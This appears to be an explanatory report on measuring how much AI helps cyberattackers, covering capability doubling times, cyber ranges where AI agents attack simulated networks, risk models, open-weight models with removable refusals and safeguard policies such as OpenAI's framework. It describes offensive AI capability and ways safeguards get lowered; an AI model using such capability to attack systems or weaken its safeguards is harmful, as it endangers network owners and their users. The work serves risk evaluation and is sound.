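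In May 2026, Google reported an exploit for a zero-day that a criminal group had planned to use on a large scale. The flaw let an attacker bypass the second login step in a widely used administration tool. Google had no log of the group's conversations with a model, but concluded that AI had probably helped because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Criminals have found zero-days without AI, so this group might have found the flaw eventually or bought a different one. Google thought its discovery of the exploit might have prevented the attack. If so, the number of recorded attacks would not include this case, even though it may be an important example of uplift.

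These cases make it likely that AI helped real attackers, in different ways and by amounts that nobody can state precisely. But a large company detected the cases and chose to publish them, so they leave out attackers who successfully use AI to hide and those who tried it and found it useless. Other evidence from 2025 suggests that AI plays a more modest role in most attacks. Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* reports that ENISA saw many kinds of attackers adopting AI, "although often in a supporting role".

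The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations, but that nobody had reported an attack in which AI carried out every stage without human involvement. It also concluded that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

### Connecting misuse to attacks

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do but often can't see what happens to the victims. Investigators can examine a victim's network but rarely see the attacker's conversations with a model. To bring these kinds of evidence together, Aguirre and colleagues recommended after RAND's trial of AI-assisted hacking that AI companies and the teams who track cyberattacks build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity.

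With such a database, researchers could check whether a group's attacks became faster or more frequent soon after it began using an agent, which would make AI a plausible reason for the change. They could also check whether attacks fell after a company banned the group's accounts. If attacks fell after many such bans, but not among similar groups that kept their access, this would come much closer to measuring counterfactual uplift than a count of attacks can. The comparison would not work if banned groups switched to another model, because their attacks might continue at the same rate even if AI was essential to them.

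The database would also need to match accounts to attackers reliably, which is becoming harder. ENISA (2026) reports that criminals, political activists and state-linked groups increasingly use similar tools and methods, so investigators have more trouble telling them apart. Companies may be reluctant to share evidence that their models helped someone commit a crime, and users have a legitimate interest in keeping their conversations private. Wide access to the database could also show attackers which of their methods investigators can recognise, so some of the most useful records would probably have to stay restricted.

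## How fast progress makes uplift results expire

Evidence about uplift describes the AI models in use when researchers collected it. This is a problem for trials, and it would also be one for a database linking AI misuse to attacks, because attackers would have moved on to newer models before the database held enough cases to analyse. How long a result stays useful depends on how quickly models improve, and several groups have tried to measure that speed in cyber.

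### How researchers measure the pace

AISI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, both use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Researchers time experts on a set of tasks, or ask them how long the tasks would take, and run the model on the same tasks. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, so its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double.

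AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

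Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its finding that the two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines. They succeeded half the time at tasks that take experts just over three hours. The study covered 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates.

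Recent estimates of the doubling time agree fairly well. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's tests of general software tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports an earlier estimate of about 5 months.

The horizons themselves depend much more on method. Peters estimated a 50% success horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, while Lyptus estimated over 3 hours for the best models of February 2026. If both figures were right and comparable, the horizon would have doubled about every 1.6 months, far faster than either study found, so much of the gap must come from differences in tasks and testing.

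One such difference is how much text a model may read and write during a task, which researchers count in tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's result from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, with no change to the model. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

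AISI is also running out of difficult tasks. Its set has only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI cannot use them to find the limit of its abilities. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Even when a doubling time is accurate, the doublings are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, some of the early doublings represented little real progress compared with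 the later ones.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range, a hardened simulated network, and solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The typical cost of a solution fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zorz. AISI has too few ranges to calculate doubling times from them. But according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), it sees no evidence that progress will slow.

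### What changes while a trial is under way

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. RAND's randomised trial of chatbots, which included GPT-5, finished in January 2026, and RAND published it on 28 May, about 9.7 months after the model's release. If the time horizon grows at a steady rate, its growth over any delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The table shows the growth since GPT-5's release at three of the measured doubling times:

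| Doubling time | By the end of January 2026 | By publication in May 2026 | By 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 5.7 months | 2.0 times | 3.2 times | 6.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 4.2 times | 10.3 times |

Publishing faster would have helped only partly. Even if RAND had published on January 31, models could already have been handling tasks about twice as long as those they handled when GPT-5 came out. The December column is the least certain because it assumes the older trends continued, but several models have exceeded them.

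These figures measure task length, not uplift. If an attack includes a step that takes an expert eight hours, a model whose horizon grows 4.2 times, from 30 minutes to about two hours, will probably still fail at that step. The same growth from four hours to about 17 could make the step easy. Uplift could therefore stay near zero for several doublings and then rise sharply, and the doubling time alone doesn't show when.

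When RAND's first trial appeared in May, it was already outdated as evidence of what novices could achieve with AI. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and in RAND's later test, AI agents using that model and a smaller one solved the challenges that most participants had failed. The switch from chatbots to agents also contributed to the difference in results.

Fast progress in cyber undermines findings of little uplift much more than findings of large uplift. A finding that AI gives little uplift can become wrong as soon as a better model appears. But a finding of large uplift usually remains a valid warning while attackers can still use that model or a better one, unless defenders fix the weaknesses the model exploited.

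### Fixed and rolling baselines

As AI improves, people can do more without the newest model. To account for this, researchers can either keep the baseline fixed at a past date or move it forward with each release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for biology. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example date in its test for deciding which types of risk, including cyber, to track. The test is whether people could already cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, without advanced AI. Because a 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, help that existing chatbots already give counts towards a new model's uplift instead of becoming part of the baseline.

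A rolling baseline measures only the gain from the latest release, so it misses how small gains accumulate. Suppose each release is 10% more helpful to attackers than the last, and a company reviews its safeguards whenever a model is at least 1.5 times as helpful as the baseline. The company would never hold a review with a rolling baseline, but with a fixed one it would hold a review at the fifth release, which would be 1.6 times as helpful as the baseline.

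The size of each step also depends on how often a company releases models. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a company that releases a model every six months will improve about 2.4-fold with each release, while one that releases monthly will improve about 1.16-fold. After a year, both companies' models will have improved almost sixfold. More frequent releases would therefore make it easier to satisfy a rule based only on the latest step, even if nobody intended to avoid the rule.

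A model can also improve without getting a new name. AISI tested an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview and found that it completed a second cyber range, which no model had completed before. Researchers who treated all versions of Mythos Preview as one model would have missed the improvement.

The fixed baseline also has practical problems. Researchers in 2026 cannot easily recreate the conditions of 2021, because search results now include AI answers and many participants have learned skills with AI's help. Ordinary hacking tools have improved too. If the AI group uses today's tools and the control group uses those of 2021, the measured uplift will include improvements that had nothing to do with AI. A fixed baseline also does not show how much one more model adds, and someone deciding whether to withhold that model needs to know that as well.

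### When a competitor moves the baseline

OpenAI's framework also addresses marginal risk. Under section 4.3, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

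This clause changes the safeguards but not the capability thresholds. A model that would have counted as High before a competitor's release still does afterwards, so OpenAI cannot use the clause to declare the model harmless. However, OpenAI judges overall risk against a world that already contains the competitor's model.

That comparison may be reasonable for one company and still produce a bad result when several companies use it. Suppose three companies each block 95% of misuse attempts, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. Each of the three could argue that attackers will use the fourth company's model anyway, and lower its own rate to 60%. If the fourth company later improved its safeguards to 95%, attackers could move to the other three. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective limits how far standards can fall, but the least careful developer still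 influences everyone else's standards. Other companies whose safety policies refer to competitors' models may not set the same conditions.

Open-weight models change the baseline more permanently because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

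AISI's range comes from different kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier model.

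Even if open models trail closed models by fewer months than before, they may be no closer in ability. If closed models double their time horizon every 8 months, an 8-month lag leaves open models with half the horizon. If closed models double it every 4.7 months, a 5.5-month lag leaves open models with somewhat less than half.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Later that July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, found that the new model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that K3 was the strongest open-weight model tested and that its safeguards didn't block offensive work. K3's deficit doesn't show that the gap had widened,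 because only three months had passed since April and a model with a lag of 4 to 7 months would still have been behind.

If the lag remains at 4 to 7 months, then before a trial as long as RAND's is published, people will be able to download a model about as capable as those it tested and remove the model's refusals. Lawfare argues that open models have already become extremely useful for organising attacks.

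Price may matter as much as ability. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An open model that only matches last year's closed model could still increase the number of attacks, because at these prices the same money buys about 45 times as many attempts.

### Ways to make results last longer

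Results from biology also go out of date, and Hong and colleagues took about two months longer than RAND to publish after their trial ended. But AISI and Lyptus have measured how quickly models improve at cyber tasks, while nobody has repeated a large laboratory trial with newer models to see how quickly its result changes. The need for physical work may slow the effect of better models in biology, since novices gained far more from AI on computer tasks than in laboratory work, but this is a guess based on models from 2025.

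Cyber evidence may expire sooner than biology evidence, but cyber re-tests are quick and cheap, so researchers can also replace at least part of it sooner.

Shared task sets would make this easier. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed standard task libraries, agreed rules for control groups, and saved model versions that stay the same throughout a study. Without saved versions, a developer can update the model or its safety filters while participants are using it, a problem that Paskov and colleagues consider specific to language models. Saved versions keep the trial consistent but don't make its result more current.

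Even good task sets become too easy as models improve. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, described models surpassing the available cyber tests as early as July. AISI and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models' time horizons would have slightly more than doubled in that time. Designers therefore have to build tasks that are too hard for current models, with little idea of how hard they will be for the next ones. Publishing the tasks also risks putting solutions into the data that developers use to train new models.

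Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift instead of measuring it each time. Researchers would take models that have already been through human uplift studies and work out how their uplift relates to their scores on ordinary benchmarks, which are standard automated tests. In the simplest form:

predicted uplift = (weight 1 × benchmark 1) + (weight 2 × benchmark 2) + …

Researchers use the old studies to set the weight of each benchmark score. They then predict a new model's uplift from its scores within hours, and run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a preset limit.

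Few studies are available for calculating the weights, and they use different tasks, participants and control groups. The relationship between benchmark scores and uplift may also fail for the most capable models, where it matters most. Suppose a model scoring 40 on a benchmark gave an uplift ratio of 1.2 and one scoring 60 gave 1.6. A straight line predicts 2.4 for a model scoring 100. But if that model can carry out the whole attack as an agent, and only 5% of people can do it unaided, the real ratio could be close to 20. All later models would also score 100, so the formula could not distinguish between them. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise fixed benchmarks for providing little evidence about real-world harm, and they present the formula only as an initial step. It could help researchers decide which models to test first, but a low prediction would be weak evidence of safety.

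Quick re-tests avoid some of these problems because they measure the new model directly. OpenAI's framework requires automated tests before every release it covers, with scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI can then order slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It treats any single test result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since people may later find better ways to use the same model. But an automated test is only as good as the evidence linking its score to the threshold, and that evidence can also become outdated.

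For cyber, the most practical approach is to reuse an old control group's results and rerun the tasks with new agents. People's abilities without AI change more slowly than AI's abilities, so results from one carefully run group of novices could serve as the baseline for several generations of models. Researchers would need a new group once AI-written exploits had spread into ordinary hacking tools, or if they wanted to study attackers who already use AI.

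A re-test with agents alone also leaves out what a person adds. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker. This omission matters little for a novice who only has to start the agent, but more for an expert who can correct the agent's mistakes.

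## What other evidence can show that AI adds to cyber risk

When researchers have no recent trial comparing people with and without AI, they can look for uplift by working out which parts of an attack AI makes easier, estimating the resulting harm with a numerical model, letting AI agents attempt whole attacks on simulated networks, or asking experts. Each approach needs a substitute for the missing control group.

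### Which parts of an attack become cheaper

An attack on a company can take many hours of skilled work. AI that saves some of those hours adds to the risk even if attackers could have done everything without it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a way to find the savings that matter most. They started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence team had catalogued.

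The researchers used these records, along with incident reports and advice from security experts, to choose several common types of attack, such as phishing and malware. They divided each into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to the final theft or damage. For each phase, they considered how much time, effort and knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard it is to repeat the work against many victims. They then designed tests of whether AI could get attackers past bottlenecks, the phases where they tend to get stuck.

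Whether AI makes an attack profitable can depend on whether it speeds up the bottleneck. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour: 10 hours to gather information, 60 to write an exploit and 30 to move through the network. It costs $10,000 and brings in $8,000 on average, so a criminal who wants a profit won't attempt it. AI that gathers information ten times as fast saves only 9 hours, and the attack still loses money. AI that halves the time needed to write the exploit saves 30 hours and cuts the cost to $7,000, which makes the attack profitable. A trial that measured only whether people succeeded might find no uplift in either case.

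Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges, and it solved 12. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and similar skills, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. They note that the challenges on avoiding detection usually needed shorter sequences of error-free commands, which may explain part of the gap. They concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or significantly help with a high-impact one. In their view, the AI of the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

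Those scores soon went out of date. The 2025 model did worst at exploiting flaws, but by late 2026 GPT-6 Cyber was writing exploits for hundreds of Linux flaws.

This kind of analysis uses an estimate of the time and money a human attacker needs for each phase instead of a control group. Rodriguez and colleagues propose comparing the time AI takes with the time people or ordinary tools take, and combining the savings into a single score. But they published only success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings, which don't show how many hours or dollars an attacker would save. An agent that solves 40% of a set of tasks might save a skilled attacker a great deal of work, or almost none if the attacker has to check everything it does.

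The 12,000 records show what people tried to do with AI, which is useful for choosing realistic tests, but an attempt may have failed or made no difference. Google has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check whether the chosen attacks represent them fairly.

### From attack steps to expected harm

A cheaper attack may also attract more attackers, and each of them may attack more often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from December 2025, tries to include all of these effects. In it, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate expected harm as a product of four factors:

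expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This resembles the formula that Anterola and colleagues use, but it splits the number of attempts in two. With invented figures, it works like this:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
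| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | none |
| Expected yearly harm | $5 million | $22.5 million | 4.5 times |

A human uplift study that measured success per attempt would find a ratio of 1.5, although harm had risen by a factor of 4.5. It could not detect the other two increases, because the researchers decide how many people take part and what they attempt. Murray and colleagues call the increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and the increase in the number of attacks, which is a factor of 3 in this example, "volume uplift".

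Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If each of the three estimates in the example is 30% too high, true harm is about 2 times the baseline. If they are all too low by the same factor, it is about 10 times. The factors can also affect one another. If the 50 new attackers are beginners who succeed only 5% of the time, while the original 100 succeed 15% of the time, expected harm is $17.5 million, or 3.5 times the baseline. Assuming a 15% success rate for the beginners too would overestimate the uplift.

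Murray and colleagues built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For the baseline, they used case studies and figures from police forces, government agencies and security companies, and an expert reviewed each model. They treated an attack as a series of necessary steps and multiplied together the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before.

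Much of the baseline data came from the previous two or three years, when some criminals already had AI. Murray and colleagues argue that AI made little difference then, since in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. If AI was already helping attackers in other ways, such as writing phishing emails, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

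The researchers estimated what AI adds using scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate each factor if attackers had it. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for total harm. The with-AI figures are therefore opinions about what a test score implies rather than observations.

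In the risk models, AI at the level of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected harm fell below the baseline in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, so a trial that measured only success would miss more of the uplift in some types of attack than in others.

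Human experts supplied the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied them by playing five invented experts. As a check, the researchers also had it estimate the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

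The two apparent falls in risk are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out some of its rare, very large losses. Suppose the baseline has a 90% chance of a $1 million loss and a 10% chance of a $100 million loss, for an average of $10.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI doubles the usual loss to $2 million, but leaves out the $100 million loss, will cut the average by more than 80%, and the model will show a fall in risk that comes only from the omission.

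The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. In the example with the table, someone who doubts that AI attracts new attackers can leave the number of attackers at 100, and harm then grows by a factor of 3 instead of 4.5. Both sides then know that they disagree about whether AI attracts new attackers and can look for evidence on it.

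As AI improves, it will also exceed the range the models were built to cover, which ends when AI can solve every task in both benchmarks. AI is already close to that point on one of them, Cybench. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of it.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges replace some of this guesswork with observation of whether an agent can complete an attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers, and a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

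The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement because each made only ten attempts. If the versions were equally capable and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would lead by at least three about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed AISI's second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence because no earlier model had completed that range.

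A failure on a range may only mean that the agent ran out of computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from AISI, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no levelling off within the budgets it tested. An attacker with more money could therefore get further with the same model.

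AISI has no control group for the cyber range "The Last Ones", but it estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would cost $2,000. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A more capable model might cost more, but even at $400 a run and a 60% success rate, each completed attack would cost about $670 on average.

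This comparison shows how much expert labour AI might replace, but not how often people would succeed without AI, which we need to know to calculate uplift. Most novices would probably never finish a 20-hour expert task, so the uplift for them could be very large. An expert who can already do the work mainly saves time and money. The 20-hour figure is also an estimate, and an expert who had attacked many similar networks might be much faster.

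As in most such exercises, nobody defended these networks, the agent started with access to them, and AISI did not penalise it for setting off alarms.

### What happens when someone defends the network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used AI agents to run the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to capture targets on two simulated networks. The researchers first left the networks undefended, then put a defending agent on one computer, and finally protected every computer, either with one agent each or with a single agent defending them all. The table shows the results when Opus 4.6 was also the defender.

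| Network | No defender | One computer defended | Every computer defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 targets | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 targets | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one computer on the larger network made little difference because the attacker could go through others with the same weakness. Defending all of them stopped the attack, and running the single agent that defended the larger network cost $1.31. But the defenders did this by making every server on that network unreachable, which at a real company would also cut off staff and customers.

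The results were more mixed on professional training ranges. On one range, the attacker took over all 16 computers when there was no defender and none when there was. On another, which imitated a company network, the defender reduced the number of captured computers by 45% and cut the attacker's speed to about a third. When a smaller AI model defended that network, the attacker took 11 of 13 computers, the same as with no defence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller model failing to change stolen passwords and partly to it locking itself out.

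The defenders had considerable advantages, including a full description of the network, its administrator passwords and, on the professional ranges, a half-hour head start on the attacker. Real defenders should also know their own networks, but they rarely know when an attack will begin. Some of the researchers work for a security company or for the firm that supplied the professional ranges, so independent replication would be valuable.

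*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes such repetition easier by openly publishing eight simulated company networks with 156 computers, most of them decoys that lead nowhere. Some networks have antivirus software, traps that record anyone who touches them, or an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. GPT-5.5, the best of six AI systems, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, and 46.3% when the researchers gave it detailed hints about the weaknesses.

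The agents were better at coping with automatic defences than at staying hidden. When antivirus software removed their code, they could change it and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly set off the traps and left warnings in the logs, which might have led a human defender to them. They also wasted time on decoys and often failed to search the computers they had broken into for information that would have taken them further. Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from beginning to end. Only some of the networks had defences, so the average of 31.7% does not show how much the defences reduced success.

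Both studies test AI attackers against AI or automatic defences, but neither had people attack the same networks. They therefore show that defence can greatly reduce an agent's success, but not whether it reduces uplift. If a defender cuts an agent's success rate from 60% to 6%, a novice who had no chance without AI still gains 6 percentage points, but a skilled attacker who would succeed 20% of the time by working quietly gains nothing from letting the agent work alone.

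Tests on real products avoid another artificial feature of ranges, which is that their designers plant the flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the easier tasks of this kind rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra. This compares two AI models, so it shows how fast capability is growing but not how well people would do without either model.

### Asking experts

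Experts can consider things that a cyber range leaves out, such as whether criminals would bother to adopt a tool or how they would collect their money. But experts may be wrong, or may follow the most confident person in the room. Structured methods try to keep experts from swaying one another by collecting separate estimates before any discussion.

Murray and colleagues used such a method for their ransomware model. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and gave final estimates. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, a complete set could require 50 estimates from each person. Murray and colleagues reduced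 the number by leaving out steps that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities, unlike numbers of attackers, cannot exceed 100%. Even so, the experts agreed least about volume, which human uplift studies do not measure.

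Some answers suggested that the task was too demanding. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline figure, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Some experts whose estimates were far from everyone else's gave ranges just as narrow, though they should usually have been less certain. An average of nine estimates can hide such problems, so the individual answers and reasons are worth publishing too.

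Past errors also give reason for caution about forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists badly overestimated how many novices would finish the core tasks in the largest biology trial, even though they were predicting the outcome of a single experiment that researchers could count. Estimating how many criminals will use AI next year is harder, and researchers may never be able to count them afterwards.

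Intelligence agencies have information that outside experts lack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, can combine secret reports on attackers with what it learns from victims. Its analysts may know that a group could not do something before it adopted AI, which is close to the comparison that public attack statistics cannot provide. But they cannot publish the most sensitive evidence, so readers must judge the agency's assessments largely by its reputation. An agency responsible for preventing attacks also has reason to warn early, since people will blame it more for a missed threat than for a false alarm.

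Official advice is weaker evidence of uplift than an assessment of what attackers can do. AISI reports that the NCSC has encouraged organisations to strengthen basic security and to use AI in their defences. This advice is sensible even if AI has so far given attackers little help, because basic security also stops ordinary attacks.

### Choosing between the substitutes

The approaches differ in what they cost and in how easily outsiders can find a mistake:

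| Evidence | Speed | Main cost | Dependence on a baseline | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and bottleneck analysis | Slow to set up, faster to repeat | Collecting records and designing tests | High: needs the human cost of each phase | Difficult if the records are private |
| Quantitative risk model | Weeks or months with human experts | Experts' time | Very high: needs a no-AI figure for every factor | Easy for the arithmetic, difficult for the estimates |
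| Cyber range | Hours or days once the range exists | Building the range | Low for capability, high for uplift | Easy if the range is open |
| Expert judgement | Days if informal, months if structured | Experts' time | High, but often unstated | Difficult, especially with secret evidence |

Cyber ranges provide the firmest evidence of what AI can do, because another team can repeat the attack and see whether it works. They provide the least evidence of how many people would use that ability. Risk models address the number of attackers directly, but they rely on estimates that nobody has been able to confirm. A bottleneck analysis falls between the two, both in how firm its evidence is and in how directly it addresses the number of attackers. It would be much stronger if researchers measured the hours that attackers save instead of inferring them from success rates.

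These approaches also share much of their evidence, so agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between independent sources. Risk models take their numbers from experts, who base their opinions partly on benchmarks and range results. If a range exaggerates AI's ability because nobody defends it, the same error can appear in an expert's estimate and then in a risk model, and all three would agree because of one test.

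Researchers could reduce this problem by asking experts to predict results before they come out. An expert might forecast how often the next model will complete a defended cyber range, or how many hours it will save a team of professional testers. The results would arrive within months and show whose estimates deserve more weight in a risk model. They would not show how many new attackers AI creates. The best evidence for that would probably be records that link misuse of AI to real attacks.

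## Whether cyber capability can serve as a trigger for halting training

A rule for halting AI training has to specify what evidence triggers the halt. The trigger could be proof that people attack more successfully with a model than without it, the weaker finding that the model completed a dangerous task in a test, or damage the model has already done.

| Trigger | What someone must show | When a halt could begin | Likely mistake |
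|---|---|---|---|
| Proven uplift | People do much better with the model than without it | After a trial, usually months later | Training continues because the trial was too small or too late |
| Demonstrated capability | The model completes a specified kind of attack in a test | Soon after the test, before release | Training stops although the model adds little |
| Observed harm | The model has contributed to real damage | After the damage | Training continues because nobody can establish AI's part in it |

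The difficulty of measuring uplift in cyber is a direct problem only for a trigger that requires proof of uplift. A trigger based on capability can be tested without a control group, although whoever writes it should have reasons to think the capability would help attackers. A trigger based on harm requires attributing the harm to AI, which is hard when criminals use AI secretly but much easier when a model causes damage during its developer's own tests, because the developer has the logs.

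A halt can be worth its cost long before anyone has proved uplift. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a pause costs $1 billion and gives a developer time to add safeguards that fully prevent misuse. If the model would otherwise make a $100 billion attack 5 percentage points more likely, the pause prevents $5 billion of expected harm. The pause is then worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that the model has this effect, which is far weaker evidence than a scientific journal would accept. Someone who thinks the pause would cost $10 billion would reject it even if the effect were certain, and a better uplift trial would not resolve that disagreement because it is about the cost of pausing.

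### What OpenAI's framework compares

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a written halt trigger for cyber. The company tracks a type of risk only if it meets five conditions, including that the harm is "net new", or not already possible without advanced AI. This test considers who the attacker is, so an attack that experts can already carry out may still qualify if AI lets amateurs do it. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

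OpenAI therefore does make a counterfactual comparison for cyber, but it makes it for the whole category. The thresholds for individual models are worded differently:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
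| Cyber | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Main consequence | Safeguards before release | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

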